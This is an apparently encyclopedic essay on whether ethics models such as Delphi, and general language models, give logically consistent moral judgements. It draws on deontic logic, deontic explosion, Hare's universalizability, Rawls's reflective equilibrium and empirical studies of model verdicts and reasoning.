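# Logical Consistency in the Moral Judgements of Trained Ethics Models

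## Ethics models and what counts as a contradiction

An ethics model is a language model that people use to get moral judgements. It takes a description of an act, or a statement about right and wrong, and returns a verdict. Some developers train models specifically for this purpose on large collections of human verdicts, and people also put moral questions to general language models such as ChatGPT. A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Ethics models sometimes give inconsistent answers, and researchers disagree about what this implies, in particular about whether such a system can have a moral theory.

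One example comes from Delphi, an ethics model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi statements adapted from psychologists' questionnaires and recorded whether it agreed. Delphi disagreed with "An action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society". It also disagreed with "An action may be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society".

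The two sentences cannot both be false. The "never" sentence means that no possible act conforms to tradition and is wrong. If that is false, then there is such a possible act, which is what the "may" sentence means. Someone who thinks the traditional practice of foot-binding was wrong, for example, has to reject the "never" sentence and accept the "may" sentence. Exactly one of the two is true, whatever the truth about tradition turns out to be.

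In one narrow case, a reader could reject both the "may" sentence and the "never" sentence without contradiction. They might take the "may" sentence to mean that conforming to tradition can be what *makes* an act wrong, and reject that claim, but also reject the "never" sentence because traditional acts are sometimes wrong for other reasons. A bare "disagree" doesn't show which reading produced it.

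### Delphi's training and its accuracy score

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi was built from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Delphi's developers started with UNICORN, a version of T5-11B already trained further on common-sense questions, because judging an act often takes some knowledge of how the world works. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and American. Most of the judgements came from a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations drawn from Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories.

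Delphi learned two main kinds of answer from the Norm Bank. About 1.2 million items pair a described act with one of three labels (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Roughly 478,000 more are statements for the model to accept or reject. To make these, the team took a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and used software to reverse the judgement to "it is rude". They then trained the model to agree with the original and disagree with the reversal.

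The training data therefore contained opposed statements with opposed answers, but nothing in it linked one answer to the other. Each item counted separately, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that systems of this type often have no mechanism for enforcing consistency. As they describe them, the reversals also swapped one judgement word for another, such as "kind" for "rude" or "okay" for "wrong". That gives a model little practice with the contrast between "never" and "may", which is where the error in the tradition pair occurred.

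Delphi's headline result is an accuracy of 92.8%. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the project, describes this as the share of unseen Norm Bank examples on which Delphi's prediction matched the crowdworkers' label. It reports that GPT-4, a general model from 2023, scored 79.5% when given no examples to learn from.

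In the 2021 results, human raters accepted 91.2% of Delphi's short phrases about acts and 94.3% of its replies to statements. The overall figure of 92.8% appears to be the mean of the two. When scored automatically on the three labels, Delphi was right 80.4% of the time, or 93.5% if "positive" and "discretionary" count as one label. It scored 98.0% on plain agreement or disagreement with a statement.

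None of these scores measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model judges many pairs of statements, each with exactly one true statement, like the tradition pair, and gets 92.8% of the individual statements right. Its answers to a pair contradict each other when one is right and the other wrong. At that accuracy, the share of contradictory pairs depends on how the errors are distributed. If the two answers to a pair are always right or wrong together, 7.2% of pairs have two wrong answers and none are contradictory. If no pair contains two errors, 14.4% are contradictory. If errors are independent, the figure is about 13.4%.

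An ethics model with a perfect score would still contradict itself wherever the labels it was scored against contradict each other. Those labels come from many people who never had to make their answers consistent with one another.

Delphi was a research demonstration, and its makers warned against using it for advice, though the public had sent it over four million queries by the time of the revised 2021 paper. The question of consistency now extends well beyond ethics models like Delphi. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) note in *Incoherent by Design?* that general language models are increasingly used for work that requires moral judgement, including decision support, content moderation and advice. These models usually reply in paragraphs rather than labels, so a tester has to extract a verdict from each reply before comparing it with others.

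### Obligatory, forbidden, permissible

Comparing verdicts takes a vocabulary in which it is clear which of them exclude which. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, supplies one. Let A be an act, say lying to protect a loved one's feelings, which Jiang and colleagues use as an example of a case where two ordinary norms pull in different directions. Then:

- O(A) means that A is obligatory: one must do it.
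- F(A) means that A is forbidden: one must not do it.
- P(A) means that A is permissible: it is not forbidden.

Only one of obligation, prohibition and permission needs to be basic, because the others can be defined from it. An act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, so F(A) = O(not A). An act is permitted when it is not forbidden, so P(A) = not F(A). It is optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces these definitions back to Ockham and Leibniz, and calls them natural though open to challenge.

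Some contradictions follow from the definitions alone, without any moral argument. If a model labels the lie both forbidden and permissible, its answers amount to F(A) and not F(A), and no fact about lying or loved ones could make both true. "Obligatory" and "optional" also contradict each other, because "optional" is defined partly as "not obligatory".

Answering both "obligatory" and "forbidden" is different, because neither answer is the denial of the other. If A is telling the lie, the two answers are O(A), one must tell it, and O(not A), one must not tell it. Nobody can comply with both, but the denial of O(A) is "A is not obligatory", which is not one of the two answers. They describe a conflict of obligations, like that of somebody who has promised one friend to come to dinner and another friend to stay away.

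Turning the conflict into a contradiction takes a further principle:

O(A) → not O(not A)

If an act is obligatory, then refraining from it is not obligatory, so no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels this principle NC, while the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* uses the more usual name, axiom D. Given D, the model's outputs O(A) and F(A) contradict each other, because O(A) implies not O(not A), which by definition is not F(A). Standard deontic logic includes D as an axiom, but some philosophers deny it.

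The table uses the lie as its example and lists every pair of yes-or-no answers to the three questions a tester is likely to ask. "No" means that the model denies the claim, so a refusal to answer or "it depends" does not count as a "no".

| Two questions about A | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory? Forbidden? | Contradiction given axiom D | Consistent: obligatory | Consistent: forbidden | Consistent: optional |
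| Obligatory? Permissible? | Consistent: obligatory | Contradiction given axiom D | Consistent: optional | Consistent: forbidden |
| Forbidden? Permissible? | Plain contradiction | Consistent: forbidden | Consistent: obligatory or optional | Plain contradiction |

Of the twelve combinations, eight are consistent, two are plain contradictions, and two are contradictions only if axiom D is assumed. Answering "no" to both "forbidden?" and "permissible?" is as much a contradiction as answering "yes" to both, but it is easy to overlook because two denials sound cautious. "Obligatory but not permissible" is by definition the same claim as "obligatory and forbidden", so it too is a contradiction only under axiom D, even though it sounds absurd without it.

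Delphi's labels fit this scheme badly. Delphi rates helping a friend as good, but few people would say that one must always help a friend, so "positive" cannot mean "obligatory". "Negative" covers everything from rudeness to murder, and some rude acts are arguably permissible. A tester who reads these labels as deontic verdicts will therefore find apparent contradictions that come from mistranslating the labels. Statements that the model accepts or rejects outright, like the tradition pair, are more reliable evidence of inconsistency.

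### What is not yet a contradiction

Researchers use "inconsistent" for a good many things besides contradiction. The differences matter, because the remedies differ and so does the blame.

The closest thing to a contradiction is a verdict that changes when the question is reworded. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel and doing it "behind other people" bad, but found it okay "if others don't see it". The last verdict is indefensible, but it contradicts the other two only if all three phrases describe the same act. Here they almost certainly do. In other cases that is disputed, since a small change of words can change what a sentence claims. *Deontological Keyword Bias (2025)*, for instance, reports that general language models became more likely to classify a sentence as expressing an obligation once it contained a word such as "must". Some of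 that may be a shallow reaction to the word, but "must" also alters the meaning of a sentence, so a changed verdict is not automatically a mistake.

Fraser and colleagues put the tradition pair under this heading, as a sign that Delphi is sensitive to wording. That may well explain how the error arose, but it describes the error poorly. The two sentences have opposite meanings rather than the same meaning in different words, so the contradiction exists whatever caused it.

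Different versions of a model can give opposite judgements without contradiction, just as a person can change their mind, because the two judgements never had to be true together. An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.04 responded to the same words with "It's acceptable". The developers had updated the software in between, after users complained about its outputs. A reversal within one version is harder to excuse, because no update explains it. General language models usually select words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently twice in a minute.

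Other cases really do differ. Delphi judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. These verdicts conflict only if the first means that killing a bear is *always* wrong. People who say such things normally mean that the act is wrong unless there are special circumstances. On that reading, the three verdicts are consistent and change as good judgement requires.

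Sometimes a model gives two cases different verdicts when the difference between them seems too slight to justify it. Delphi judged it okay to practise drums at noon and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30. There might be a reason for this, such as a building's quiet hours beginning at 12:30. Without some such reason the verdicts are arbitrary, but they contradict each other only if we add the principle that fifteen minutes make no difference. Fraser and colleagues count another pair of verdicts as inconsistent, and this too depends on an added assumption. Delphi tended to reject the statement that an act can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition, but to accept the statement that an act can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures. The researchers treat both statements as expressions of one underlying value, but many Protestants have held that scripture is binding and tradition is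 not.

Disagreement between schools of moral thought should also be treated separately, especially with general models, which can be prompted to argue from almost any standpoint. A model does not contradict itself if it condemns a lie when asked to reason as a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules, regardless of results) and approves the same lie when asked to reason as a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the good they produce). Nokhiz and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers only with others it gave under the same school, so that a change of standpoint cannot explain any contradiction they find.

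### Judgements, views and theories

A definite contradiction shows that a model's answers are inconsistent. Whether it is also evidence about the model's morality depends on what one takes the answers to be part of, such as a single moral view.

A judgement is one answer about the moral status of one act or statement. A moral view is a body of moral commitments, systematic or not, that one can attribute to a person or a system. Most adults have a moral view, but few have a moral theory, which is a set of principles that implies verdicts on cases and explains them. Utilitarianism is one such theory. Given the facts about who gains and who suffers from a lie, it yields a verdict on that lie and a reason that applies to other lies.

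A correct judgement reveals little about the theory behind it, if there is one. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. As Fraser and colleagues observe, a utilitarian and a deontologist would probably both accept that ranking. They disagree about whether the less bad option is acceptable at all, since the deontologist calls both wrong. Telling the two theories apart requires many answers and some confidence that those answers reflect a single theory, and contradictions between them reduce that confidence.

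Fraser and colleagues argue that if Delphi can judge situations it has never seen, it must have learned some general principles. Its answers to their questionnaires also suggested a fairly steady moral outlook, with exceptions. But the inference to general principles seems a little hasty, because a system might judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Its verdicts could then form a pattern regular enough to describe, even if nothing in the pattern explained them. Such a pattern would be some evidence that the system has a moral view, but weaker evidence that it has a moral theory.

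Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, argue that a finished moral framework, with its general principles settled for good, must be consistent, but that the judgements used to build it may conflict. They were replying to critics who objected that a system which learns from people who disagree will inherit their conflicts, and so cannot serve even as a starting point for ethics. Moral philosophers commonly begin from conflicting judgements and work by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree.

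This is a convincing defence of Delphi's training data, but a weaker one of its answers. The developers acknowledge that Delphi does not carry out the adjusting, so on their own account it only supplies raw material for a theory. (They later built a hybrid version that does some reconciling after the fact.) It is also not obvious that a machine should get the allowances people get. Fraser and colleagues quote a critic of an earlier project ("An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy") and doubt that familiar sources of human inconsistency, such as emotion and self-interest, excuse a computer model.

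The field is divided among three positions on contradictory answers. One is that they cannot amount to a moral theory, because a theory has to specify which acts are forbidden, and contradictory answers forbid an act and also permit it. Another is that a model can contradict itself and still have a moral view, as people do, if enough of its other answers are coherent. The third is that some moral inconsistency is justified, so a model whose answers never conflicted might be getting morality wrong.

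## The case that self-contradicting answers are not a moral theory

Most lists of what a moral theory needs include consistency. An inconsistent theory might just be a bad theory, or it might not be a theory at all. Critics of ethics models need the second, stronger claim to argue that contradictory answers cannot amount to a moral theory.

### What philosophers ask of a theory

The philosopher Mark Timmons says in the textbook *Moral Theory* (2002) that a moral theory should be consistent, give definite verdicts across a wide range of cases (determinacy), and offer principles that people can apply with information they can usually get (applicability). Timmons also wants a theory to fit and explain the moral convictions that people keep after careful thought.

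Brad Hooker holds that right and wrong depend on which rules would have the best consequences if nearly everyone adopted them. In the *Introduction* (2000) to *Ideal Code, Real World*, he sets out five criteria for a plausible moral theory. According to Levy's summary in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism* (2008), such a theory starts from attractive general beliefs about morality, is internally consistent and coheres with considered convictions. It also identifies a fundamental principle that explains those convictions and justifies them impartially, and it helps with questions on which people are unsure or disagree.

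| Standard | What it would require of an ethics model |
|---|---|
| Consistency | No two answers that exclude each other, such as "forbidden" and "permissible" for one act |
| Determinacy | A verdict on most acts, rather than "it depends" or a refusal |
| Applicability | Verdicts that turn on facts a user can find out and include in the question |
| Fit with considered convictions | "Wrong" for torturing people for fun, and the expected answer in other cases that hardly anyone disputes |
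| Explanatory power | Reasons that account for the verdicts and carry over to other cases |

Delphi's 92.8% accuracy is relevant to only one row of the table, fit with convictions. Even there it is only loosely relevant, because it measures agreement with crowdworkers' quick labels rather than with convictions that have survived careful thought.

Philosophers disagree about how determinate a moral theory must be. Timmons expects the best theory to contain several basic duties with no master principle to rank them, and so to leave the moral status of many acts open. Reviewing Timmons's textbook in *Book Notes*, Heathwood (2007) objected that such a theory fails to the extent that it is silent, because it was meant to answer the question "What should I do?" Hooker, in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* (2018), allows that the best theories may leave some questions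 indeterminate, and thinks that applying any theory takes judgement. None of them allows contradiction in the same way. An ethics model that often replies "it depends" could therefore still have a moral theory, though a limited one.

But these are standards for a *plausible* theory, and a theory can be implausible. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that Gottlob Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction. It was still a theory, since it had axioms and Russell derived the contradiction from them.

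An ethics model gives verdicts without axioms. Hooker holds that a moral theory consists of an ultimate answer to why acts are required or prohibited, for example that principles nobody could reasonably reject require or prohibit them. Even a consistent list of verdicts is not such an answer, though it may be evidence of one.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

In standard deontic logic, a single conflict of obligations makes every act obligatory. The proof uses two rules that look harmless. The first, agglomeration, combines O(A) and O(B) into O(A and B), so someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to feed the dog ought to feed both. The second, inheritance, extends an obligation to whatever it logically implies, so someone who ought to feed both ought to feed the cat.

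Suppose a model answers that telling a certain lie (act A) is both obligatory and forbidden. Let B be any act, such as burning down the library.

1. O(A). This is the answer "obligatory".
2. O(not A). This is the answer "forbidden".
3. O(A and not A), from 1 and 2 by joining.
4. "A and not A" implies B, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.
5. O(B), from 3 and 4 by inheritance.

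The two answers about a lie therefore imply an obligation to burn down the library and, by the same steps, an obligation not to. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The proof does not use axiom D, the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Someone who rejects D, and so denies that the two answers contradict each other, must therefore still accept that everything is obligatory. A theory with that consequence cannot distinguish right from wrong, so it has no content as a moral theory.

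Several logicians have replied by weakening one of the two rules. Bas van Fraassen, in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), gave up joining as a general rule. On his account, someone can be obliged to do A and obliged not to do A without being obliged to do both, which would be impossible. But people rely on joining all the time. In John Horty's example, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and he ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to do alternative service, and reaching that conclusion requires joining the two obligations.

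The natural repair is to join only obligations that are compatible with each other, but explosion still follows. From O(A), inheritance gives O(A or B). "A or B" is compatible with "not A", as long as one can burn down the library without telling the lie, so the repaired rule joins O(A or B) with O(not A) to give O((A or B) and not A). "(A or B) and not A" entails B, so inheritance gives O(B), an obligation to burn down the library.

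Horty's solution, in *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (2003), starts from a set of basic obligations, sorts them into the largest groups whose members are compatible, and derives further obligations from one group at a time. Smith's two obligations belong to the same group, so the conclusion about alternative service still follows. The obligations to lie and not to lie belong to different groups, and neither group implies anything about libraries.

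Lou Goble's *A Logic for Deontic Dilemmas* (2005) restricts inheritance instead, so that an obligation extends to what the obligatory act implies only if that act is also permissible. In a conflict the act isn't permissible, so the restriction prevents the explosion, but it also blocks some ordinary reasoning. If somebody both ought and ought not to drive a friend to hospital, Goble's rule does not let them infer from the first obligation that they ought to drive.

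These logics show that a set of principles can contain a conflict of obligations and still separate what one must do from what one need not. This answers the explosion argument well in general, but it helps an ethics model less. Horty's method requires knowing which obligations are basic, and nothing in a model's answers marks "you must be honest" as basic and "you must tell Ann the truth about her haircut" as a consequence of it.

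These logics also do not deal with plain contradictions, such as labelling the same lie both forbidden and permissible. Classical logic derives every statement from such a contradiction without using any rule about obligation. Preventing this requires a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Adopting one is a much bigger concession than changing the rules for "ought".

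These proofs also apply awkwardly to a language model, because explosion concerns what a set of answers implies, and a model need not output what its answers imply. Delphi contradicted itself about tradition but did not go on to agree with every statement its testers tried. A defender can treat one of two conflicting answers as a mistake and keep the rest, as people do with each other. But somebody has to decide which answer is the mistake, and cannot do so from the two answers alone.

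### Directions nobody can follow

Another argument is that ethics is meant to guide action, and contradictory principles can't. Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* compares them to the instruction "Open the window but don't open the window". Nobody can comply with it, so whoever hears it still doesn't know what to do. Heathwood makes a similar complaint about indeterminate theories, but contradictory ones seem worse, because a theory that both requires and forbids an act makes people wrongdoers whatever they do, while an indeterminate theory leaves them to their own judgement.

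The guidance argument and the explosion argument are strongest against different pairs of answers. Nobody can act on both "obligatory" and "forbidden", whether or not axiom D makes them a contradiction. "Forbidden" and "permissible" plainly contradict each other, but a cautious person can respect both answers by not doing the act, because nobody has to use a permission. That person still can't learn from the answers whether the caution was necessary, which matters a good deal if the act is, say, ending a relative's medical treatment.

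A model that contradicts itself about white lies can still give clear directions about theft. To conclude that the model gives no guidance at all, a critic needs either the principle of explosion, which says that a contradiction implies every statement, or evidence that the contradictions are widespread.

People who consult a model may never see it contradict itself. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT more than once whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and got arguments on both sides. They then gave each of several hundred Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. Some judged whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and others whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

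Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. About 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

Each participant received clear direction, but its content depended on which answer ChatGPT happened to produce. The experiment does not show that ChatGPT had no moral theory at the time, since a human adviser who held one but misreported it at random might have swayed people just as well. But it does mean that the guidance argument should focus on a different problem. Users of an ethics model usually get one instruction rather than two opposite ones, and may have no way of knowing that they could as easily have got the opposite.

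### Like cases

R. M. Hare treated a related fault as a misuse of moral language. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to calling wrong any other act exactly like it in its non-moral features. Suppose someone says that Ann ought to repay a debt but that Beth, in exactly the same position, need not, and can point to no difference between them. On Hare's view, this person has not understood the word "ought". If he is right, the critics have the stronger claim they need, that verdicts which vary without any difference between the cases are not proper moral judgements, let alone a moral theory.

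Philosophers use the principle to reject proposals. Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* discusses an example from Alastair Norcross, who considers the view that an act is wrong if and only if punishing the person who did it would have the best consequences. Two people might do the same thing in exactly similar circumstances, with the same intentions and results, yet punishing one might do good while punishing the other would not. The view would then make one act wrong and the other not. Hooker accepts the objection and amends the view so that wrongness depends on the effects of punishing more or less any mentally competent adult who does the act.

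Still, Norcross refuted a recognisable theory of wrongness. Universalizability showed that it was false, but it counted as a theory because it had a principle from which anyone could work out where it would go wrong.

When an ethics model gives opposite verdicts on the same question, no difference between the cases can justify them, because there is none. Delphi came close to this when its verdicts on torturing a cat changed with the phrase used to say it was done unobserved. When two cases are only similar, Hare's principle allows different verdicts if one can name a relevant difference between the cases.

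Philosophers have no agreed procedure for resolving inconsistencies between moral judgements about different cases. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, observes that most people who reason from case to case are not very explicit about how they resolve the inconsistencies they find. But an adviser with a moral theory should at least be able to state the difference between two cases it judges differently, and apply the same distinction to a third.

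### Opinions, verdicts and policies

Delphi's developers counted the diversity of their crowdworkers' judgements as a strength, even though a model can inherit contradictions from it. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) think this confuses descriptive ethics, which records what people believe is right, with normative ethics, which is about what *is* right. A good record of a divided public's beliefs will contain conflicting judgements.

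Delphi's developers presented it as descriptive, but it outputs judgements such as "It's wrong" rather than reports such as "some people object to this". Talat and colleagues hold that issuing a moral judgement is normative regardless of context. They argue that praising conflicting labels as material for such a system amounts to saying that an ideal ethical model ought to contradict itself.

Suppose that 60% of crowdworkers call a lie wrong and 40% call it acceptable. Talat and colleagues point out that a well-trained model can at best match the spread of opinion in the population that produced its labels. Here it would give "wrong" a probability of 60%, which describes that opinion exactly. But if the model draws its verdicts at random from those probabilities, two users who ask the same question will get opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

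Developers can avoid this by having the model always output the likelier verdict, so diverse labels do not force a model to contradict itself on a given question, though the majority's answers to different questions may still conflict. Talat and colleagues also object to the averaging. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox, but there is no such check for average moral opinion. They give anti-Roma prejudice in parts of Europe as an example of a majority view that a model could inherit.

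The charge that the developers are in effect recommending self-contradiction goes too far, since conflicting labels can be a starting point for revision, as in reflective equilibrium. But defenders of a contradictory model still have to decide whether its answers describe or prescribe. If "It's wrong" is a moral verdict, the model contradicts itself. If it is shorthand for "people would call it wrong", the contradictions are harmless, but the model is then a sort of opinion poll with no moral theory of its own.

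A tester should check that both verdicts are moral before counting them as a contradiction. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking it if you're pregnant. Talat and colleagues take the first answer to reflect a religious rule and the second a health question. An answer of "you should" on health grounds does not contradict "you shouldn't" on moral grounds.

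Fraser and colleagues quote the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques's remark that an algorithm is a policy, not a person. Jaques was criticising the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A human driver makes one choice in one emergency, while whoever programs the cars chooses for all such emergencies. An ethics model also acts as a policy. If a tired doctor gives two similar patients opposite advice, tiredness explains the lapse and perhaps excuses it, but a model that does the same will keep doing so for everyone who asks until somebody changes it.

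This removes some excuses for inconsistency, but a policy can be inconsistent and still be a policy. Tax codes, for example, contain conflicting provisions, which courts resolve. Different outcomes also do not always mean that a policy is inconsistent. A hospital that draws lots for its last ventilator deliberately treats two similar patients differently, under a rule it can state and defend.

When an ethics model gives opposite advice at random, no court or stated rule backs that advice. Talat and colleagues add that there may be nobody accountable for it either. A crowdworker could in principle defend a label, they argue, but the model recombines many people's labels into its verdicts.

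### A model that permits everything

A model could call every act permissible and answer "no" to any question about whether an act is forbidden or obligatory. Its answers would make every act optional, and they would never contradict each other, with or without axiom D. The model would treat like cases alike, because it would treat all cases alike, and it would give a verdict on every act. It would get a perfect score on a test that only counted contradictions. But it would also call torturing people for fun permissible, and Hooker cites the wrongness of that as a conviction so secure that any moral theory should agree with it.

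Consistency is therefore not sufficient for an acceptable moral theory, and requiring more structure does not help much. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1986) describes three requirements of coherence, including consistency, and notes that a theory can meet all three without producing a single attractive verdict. Sayre-McCord's example of a coherent theory is utilitarianism, because one principle resolves every conflict and justifies the rest of the theory. "Nothing is forbidden" is also one principle, and all the permissive model's verdicts follow from it. The model is unacceptable because those verdicts conflict with considered convictions.

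Even if a model's verdicts were consistent and acceptable, they would not show that it had a moral theory. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare a system that predicts moral verdicts to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The second system would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and predicting their answers would not make it competent at mathematics. They think Delphi models common moral intuitions in much the same way.

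Most testing has nevertheless focused on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels. Only 28 checked consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Thirty-three asked models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether a model's verdicts were actually based on the justifications it gave.

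Reasonable people disagree about many hard cases, so Snoswell and colleagues think matching a reference verdict often shows little. They would look for what people expect of a reasonable person: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across morally similar situations, and mistakes that are themselves reasonable. The permissive model is consistent but largely lacks the other qualities.

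Kilov and colleagues tried to test the steps that lead to a verdict. They asked six general models to pick out the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions, and about 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. On scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any step, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than the public at picking out what mattered.

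Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. Perhaps training in ethics does not help with everyday cases, or perhaps the non-expert judges could not recognise better reasoning. The models were released in 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The reversal is still a good reason not to rely on verdicts about tidy scenarios, where the writer has already decided which facts are relevant.

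Asking for reasons raises a further problem, since a model can give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes work by Samway and colleagues on more than 50 models and 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained a verdict afterwards. If the explanation depends on when it is given, at least one of the two is probably not the real basis of the verdict.

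The same overview reports a study by Nunes and colleagues of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two models from 2023. The general values these models endorsed accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of particular cases. The human figure was 17% to 38%, but even that hardly suggests that most people apply a theory.

One way to test a reason is to change the case so that the reason no longer applies and see whether the verdict changes. Another is to check whether the model applies the reason in a new case where it should. For Snoswell and colleagues, a justification has value only to the extent that the agent would treat it as equally binding in similar situations. If a model judges a lie wrong because it deceives someone who trusted the speaker, it should judge a bluff at poker less harshly, and should also judge a friend wrong to stay silent in order to mislead. Like Frege, a model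 that passed many such tests would have principles definite enough for somebody to refute, which a bare list of verdicts lacks.

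## The case that a model can have a moral view despite contradictions

Few people could pass the tests for whether a model has a moral theory, yet nobody concludes that the rest have no morals. Someone may condemn lying, but lie to a friend about a haircut and think the lie was kind. People who know them can still tell what they care about and guess how they would judge a case of cruelty or theft. By this argument, a model should be judged the same way. If most of its answers form a pattern, the pattern is evidence of a moral view, and a contradiction is either a mistake within that view or a sign that two of its commitments conflict.

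Human moral judgement is inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, people's verdicts on hypothetical cases, even those of professional philosophers, depend on arbitrary factors such as the order in which they read the cases. The morality people share may also be inconsistent, a possibility Brand Ballard (2003) explores in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*. If so, a model that learned this shared morality perfectly would contradict itself.

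Defenders add that one can build a moral theory from contradictory judgements, but this is separate from the claim that the model has a moral view. A philosopher might build a theory from the answers to an opinion survey, but the theory would belong to the philosopher, not the survey.

### From judgements to principles

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to find moral principles by starting from people's judgements about cases. These people, whom he calls competent judges, have at least normal intelligence, know ordinary facts about the world, keep an open mind, allow for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls doesn't define them by their moral opinions, because a principle is supposed to gain support from matching their judgements, and it would be circular to pick judges who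 already accept it.

Only some judgements by competent judges count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain. The case must be a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judge must not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because the verdict would then not be a fair test of that principle. The verdict must also be stable, meaning that competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. If a third of them decide one way, a third the opposite way and a third cannot decide, none of those verdicts counts.

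The philosopher then looks for a set of principles that would yield the same verdicts if somebody deliberately applied them to the same cases. Rawls calls this an explication. Fewer principles are better. An explication fails if it yields no verdict, or the wrong one, on any of the selected cases.

Rawls adds further tests of whether the principles are reasonable. Competent judges should accept them after open discussion, and the principles should settle cases that had puzzled the judges. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the judges should sometimes conclude that the judgement was mistaken. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that the person could not have changed by choosing to, but many withdraw the blame when they hear the principle it violates.

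That last test became central to Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, which he set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to their initial judgements, which they correct only slightly. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may give up any judgement, however sure of it they initially were. Nobody can consider every principle and argument, so in practice philosophers compare a few.

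Reflective equilibrium allows contradictory judgements at the start. Some philosophers would exclude them, but most defenders of the method reply that deciding which judgement to drop is part of the method. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, many contradictory judgements often remain even after excluding those that rest on bad information, faulty deduction or self-interest.

### What Delphi contributes

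Rawls never carried out the 1951 procedure. Jiang and colleagues (2025) present Delphi as a large-scale implementation of it, in which crowdworkers supply the judgements and a neural network finds the patterns. They start from cases rather than principles because, they argue, AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, and researchers who chose the rules would be imposing more of their own values. They leave the rest of reflective equilibrium, in which principles correct the judgements, to later work.

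Delphi follows even Rawls's 1951 procedure only loosely. The developers used the labels in their source datasets as they stood, without selecting for anything like Rawls's competent judges. Many of the situations came from real quarrels on Reddit, but the crowdworkers read a short description and did not hear from everyone involved. One source dataset left out divisive topics such as mercy killing, which is a rough version of the stability test, but it supplied only about 21,000 of the 1.7 million examples. The largest difference is that Rawls's procedure ends with principles in ordinary language, while Delphi produces more verdicts, and a philosopher would still have to work out what principles, if any, fit them.

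In their 2022 defence of Delphi's conflicting training data, Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to build a theory from such judgements. Some philosophers follow the example of natural science, where early measurements regularly conflict and scientists correct them with better samples or better theory. Others start from conflicting intuitions and try to extract the most fundamental principles.

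Either method could turn contradictory judgements into a theory, but someone has to apply it. Whether Delphi itself has a moral view depends on its answers.

### Delphi's answers to three questionnaires

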